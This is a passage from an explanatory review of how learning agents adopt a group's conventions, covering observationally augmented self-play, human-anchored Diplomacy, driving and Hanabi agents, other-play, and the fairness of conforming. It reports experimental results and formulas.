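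- **Encoding handwritten digits (10 trials).** One network compressed an image into a short code and another reconstructed the image from it. The newcomer had to learn an existing network's code. With 32 paired and 2,048 unpaired examples, ASP's reconstructions were nearly as good as those of a network using its own code.
- **Pulling levers in order (20 trials).** Three agents with different ID numbers exchanged messages, and each then had to pull the lever that matched its place in the numerical order. OSP and ASP both beat cloning by a wide margin, and ASP gained more from a small number of pairs.

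In every test, ASP did as well with some number of pairs as the other methods did with twice that number, but its advantage shrank once pairs were plentiful. A separate team also supported the original paper by finding that OSP beat cloning in the lever game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich had not tried.

ASP's own weakness is that the adversary pushes the newcomer towards the wrong convention if the unpaired data do not represent the group's full range of behaviour. If only one action had been recorded, the adversary would push the newcomer to take that action all the time. Tucker and colleagues had this problem early in development, and dealt with it by collecting more unpaired data and giving the adversary less weight. They say it is easy to detect because the newcomer fools the adversary but does badly in self-play.

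### Mixed, unsettled and human groups

Every group in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments followed a single convention, but real groups are often mixed. If 70% of drivers in the two-driver game keep left and the newcomer cannot tell in advance which ones do, its best choice is to keep left, which earns 0.7 on average. OSP's policies have no memory, so they cannot adjust to each partner over several encounters.

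Partners may also be able to follow more than one convention. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) give the example of a new cook, who can fit in with a kitchen's existing division of tasks or try to change it if the others have the skills for a better one. The researchers train an agent with a memory alongside some partners that know a single convention and others that can adapt to several, so it has to test what each partner can do. In their experiments, the agent did better with such partners than earlier methods did. An OSP newcomer aims for the convention in the recordings without testing what its partners can do, even when they could easily switch to a better one.

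The experiments provide little evidence about groups that are not in equilibrium. Except for the hunters, the groups had the same kind of training and the same rewards as the newcomers, so the equilibrium assumption was about as safe as it could be. If a group's habits are inefficient or still changing, there may be no equilibrium that fits the recordings, and the weight on the data then matters more. *Learning Social Conventions in Markov Games* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018), the first version of the paper, compared a fixed weight with one that shrinks during training and found little difference. But it made that comparison in the same three games, where reward and recordings mostly agree.

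Working with people would be a harder test for several reasons. The recordings in these experiments contained exactly what each agent observed and did, whereas a recording of human drivers leaves out where they were looking and often where they were going. People also make mistakes and differ from one another, and no simulator perfectly reproduces their surroundings or aims. In their 2022 article *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah pointed out that Lerer and Peysakhovich had not evaluated OSP with human partners, and recruited people online to try it.

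## Does the approach work with people, and what does it offer cooperative AI?

Agents that combine self-play with recorded human behaviour have done well with people in the board game Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi, and with replays of human traffic. Their training methods are related to OSP but differ from it. Most first train an anchor policy, a fixed imitation of human play, and then pull the learning agent towards it.

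### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all write their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the move. Two players who want to attack a third must settle who attacks and who supports, which is a coordination game inside a competitive one. A player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so seven equal players would each score 1/7, or 14.3%.

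Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. In a two-player version of the game, where self-play has the same guarantee as in Go, DORA averaged 78% against top human players after an adjustment for luck. In the seven-player game, a single DORA scored only 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games. A single SearchBot among six DORAs did far worse, at 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs were also incompatible, each scoring below 8% among six copies of the other. DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of a weaker agent that imitated human players, so skill can partly make up for an unfamiliar convention.

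Lerer was one of DORA's four authors. He was also a joint first author of its successor, Diplodocus, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, presented. They cite the 2019 paper for the point that a complex game may have any number of conventions, of which people use only a few. Diplodocus plans its moves with a modified reward:

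$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the ordinary expected reward, $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy, and $\lambda_i$ sets the strength of the pull towards that anchor. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a\pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the agent favours actions that people rarely take.

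If $Q(a)$ is the expected reward from action $a$, the best policy under this formula is proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda_i}$. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The agent will choose B as often as A only if B's expected reward is higher by $\lambda_i\ln 9\approx 2.2\lambda_i$. With $\lambda_i=0.1$ that difference is 0.22, which is large in a game worth 1 in total. With $\lambda_i=0.0001$ it is 0.0002, so the anchor does little more than break ties.

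When Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves, it assumes that their $\lambda$ may lie anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, which allows for both people who play by habit and people who calculate. It chooses its own moves with $\lambda=0.0001$, except on the first turn, when it stays closer to human openings. It needs only a reasonable model of how people play, including their mistakes, whereas OSP assumes that the whole group is at an equilibrium.

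Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. One of the agents, BRBot, had learned a best response to a fixed imitation of people. Two others were versions of Diplodocus trained with different values of $\lambda$.

| Agent (50 games each) | Average score | Standard error |
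|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points |

Diplodocus-High led DORA by 14 points, with a standard error of about 5 on the difference, which is good evidence that human data helped. Its lead over BRBot was only 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so the tournament cannot show that the anchor is better than learning a best response to an imitation. The gap was clearer in games among AI agents, where Diplodocus scored 28–29% and BRBot 18%. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as their preferred partner.

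The same study tested whether starting from human play is enough. An agent called DNVI began as an imitation of people and then trained by ordinary self-play. As it trained, it became steadily worse at predicting human moves, and it scored 15% among the AI agents, barely more than DORA's 13%. A good starting point can determine the outcome in the simple games of the 2019 theorem, but it did not in Diplomacy, which supports Lerer and Peysakhovich's decision to keep using the data throughout training.

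### Driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, returned to the 2019 paper's main example and measured how much human driving data self-play needs. Their simulated drivers gained 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training lasted 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The anchor came from recorded human driving, in one case only 30 minutes of it, made up of 200 nine-second clips.

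They then put each trained driving agent into 10,000 new scenes, in which all the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision is at-fault if the agent drives into something ahead of it.

| Human driving used | Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
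| 30 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 52 days | Imitation | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a leading imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. But the agent also left the road more often, so the share of scenes it completed without either kind of failure rose only from 96.7% to 96.8%. The remaining at-fault collisions were milder. Of the collisions the researchers analysed for severity, 2.0% exceeded 15 mph, compared with 23.3% for plain self-play.

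The penalty in this study is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\rho_\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o))\big],$$

where $\rho_\pi$ is the distribution of observations the agent meets while driving. For any one observation, the divergence equals $-\sum_a\tau(a\mid o)\log\pi(a\mid o)$ plus a constant. That is OSP's agreement term with the anchor's predictions in place of a recorded action. The important difference is where it applies. OSP compares the agent with the group only in recorded situations and leaves self-play to work out the rest. Cornelisse and colleagues compare the agent with the anchor in every situation it gets into, including many that no recording covers.

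This gives the agent guidance everywhere, but some of it is guesswork. On its own, the 30-minute anchor completed only 37% of scenes without a failure, while the agent trained with it completed 97%, so self-play corrected most of the anchor's errors. The ten-minute anchor completed 24%, and the agent trained with it had more collisions overall than one trained with no human data. The 2019 theorem shows that correct observations can never hurt in the games it covers, but that result doesn't extend to an anchor's guesses.

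It's also unclear whether the data mainly taught the agent a convention. Reinforcement learning gives more weight to rewards that come sooner, so drivers trained by plain self-play hurried, finishing a scene in 3.8 seconds on average. With the anchor they took 6.4 seconds, kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions. Some of this is convention, but some is a preference for unhurried driving that the reward left out. OSP uses data to choose among equilibria of a game whose rewards are already right, whereas here the data probably helped correct the rewards as well.

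The researchers used more data from real traffic than the 30 minutes in the anchor. All their self-play agents, with and without an anchor, trained on real road maps with starting positions and destinations from recorded scenes. With the 30-minute anchor, agents that practised in only ten scenes had an at-fault rate of 14%, compared with 0.7% for agents that practised in 50,000.

Replayed traffic is also an imperfect substitute for people, because a recorded car will not brake for the agent or take advantage of its caution, and may drive into it from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold on real roads. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, their drivers with anchors built from at least 30 minutes of data had at-fault collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the imitation model. The advantage over imitation therefore largely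 disappears where coordination is hardest.

### Hanabi

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested two agents with people. Both agents learned from about 235,000 online games. The simpler one was a best response to an imitation of human players. The other, piKL3, used an anchor at several stages of training and play. Each of 56 volunteers played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which was which. The volunteers averaged 17.2 out of 25 with piKL3, 16.7 with the simpler agent and 14.5 with the experts, with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5. The two agents' scores were too close to separate, but both agents were at least competitive with experts as partners for strangers. When the volunteer was also an expert, the human pair averaged 23.1, against 19.3 with piKL3. Experts share well-known conventions,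 and the agents had learned from a more mixed population.

In the 2022 paper, the researchers suggest that OSP might perform poorly on data pooled from players of different skill levels, but they did not test this. The suggestion is plausible because OSP searches for one equilibrium that fits all the recordings.

They also say that the main limitation of their own method is that it needs large amounts of data. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built a public test around this limitation. They released only 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them for two players, and kept more than 100,000 others to build "human proxies", agents that imitate people and serve as test partners. The table gives the average scores of some of their two-player baselines.

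| Method | Human games used | Score with proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitation | Released games | 19.41 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play with anchor | Released games | 12.76 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Imitation alone | Released games | 2.12 |

Self-play with an anchor beat each of its two components used alone, as in the driving study, but off-belief learning, which discourages private codes, beat every method that used the released games. Those methods probably had too little data. The proxies were trained with the same anchored procedure on 101,096 two-player games, and averaged 22.76 with copies of themselves. A road map and a collision penalty already determine much of how to drive, whereas the Hanabi players in this dataset use many signalling conventions, which a small sample covers poorly. OSP was not among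 the baselines, so its performance with the released games is unknown.

### Conventions without data

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI can help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Allan Dafoe and colleagues' 2020 agenda for the field, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, includes building agents that can cooperate and tools that help others cooperate. OSP contributes to the first kind of work by producing an agent that adapts to a group, so the group doesn't have to adapt to the agent.

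Other-play, which Lerer and Peysakhovich developed with Hengyuan Hu and Jakob Foerster, is an alternative for cases where nobody can observe the partners in advance. It aims at zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well at the first meeting with partners one has neither trained with nor observed. The designer supplies the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi. During training, the partner plays the same policy under a random relabelling $\phi$, and the agent learns

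$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $J$ is the shared reward. A private code fails this test, because relabelling scrambles it.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this by changing their ten-lever game so that one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two trained separately match one time in nine. Other-play agents choose the 0.9 lever, the only one that two strangers can both identify. In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32, or from 17.65 to 22.07 when agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15. This suggests that people also avoid arbitrary signals with a new partner.

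Other-play assumes that the partner has reasoned in the same way. If the partners are an established group that always pulls the third lever, the other-play agent pulls the 0.9 lever and earns nothing, while an OSP agent learns which lever to pull from a single observation. Other-play also cannot choose a side of the road, because left and right do equally well against a randomly relabelled partner. However, OSP needs a group to observe, so it cannot help when, for example, several firms' new vehicles meet for the first time. A designer should generally use recordings of the group if a few are available, and otherwise have the agent avoid arbitrary choices.

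A designer can program a well-known convention directly, as makers of self-driving cars do for which side of the road to drive on. Tucker and colleagues accept this, but point out that programming conventions fails in situations nobody foresaw. Learning matters most for the many small conventions that no one has written down.

### Should an agent conform?

Conforming is clearly right when the choice is arbitrary, such as which side of the road to drive on. Lerer and Peysakhovich also say that agents should respect conventions about politeness and how a team divides its tasks, which are less neutral.

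Suppose a team of two has a light job worth 3 to whoever does it and a heavy job worth 1, and neither person earns anything if both choose the same job. Either division is an equilibrium, even if one person always gets the heavy job. OSP would learn whichever division appears in the recordings, just as it would learn to forage from foragers in the Stag Hunt. Its objective does not measure whether a convention is fair or efficient.

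In practice, designers make part of this judgement when they choose whom to record. Cornelisse and colleagues used only the recordings of the expert driving the data-collection car, partly because they could not vouch for the quality of the other drivers. Their agent therefore learned from careful professionals rather than average traffic. That was sensible for safety, but it still meant deciding which behaviour deserved copying. For politeness or the division of work, people may disagree about who the experts are.

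OSP can also cause problems when interests conflict, because it trains the newcomer to maximise its own reward. If the group is at an equilibrium, the newcomer cannot gain by departing from the convention, which gives the group some protection. But real people are seldom exactly at an equilibrium, so an agent with a good model of them may find ways to gain by making them worse off. In Diplomacy, players are supposed to do this. Diplodocus-High's 27% left 73% for the six people at the table, compared with about 86% if all seven had shared equally. Modelling human conventions helped it win but did not make it give any more weight to the other players' success.

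Large numbers of conforming agents could also make a bad convention harder to change. In the one-move Stag Hunt, the payoffs are 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and 0 for hunting alone. Suppose 60% of the population are agents with fixed policies, trained on recordings of foragers. Even if every human switched to hunting, a hunter would meet another hunter only 40% of the time and average 0.8, less than the 1 from foraging. Retraining the agents would remove the obstacle, but OSP would need recordings of hunters, and people would have little reason to start hunting until the agents had changed. The designer would have to produce the examples some other way, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did when they altered the rewards to create their artificial hunters.
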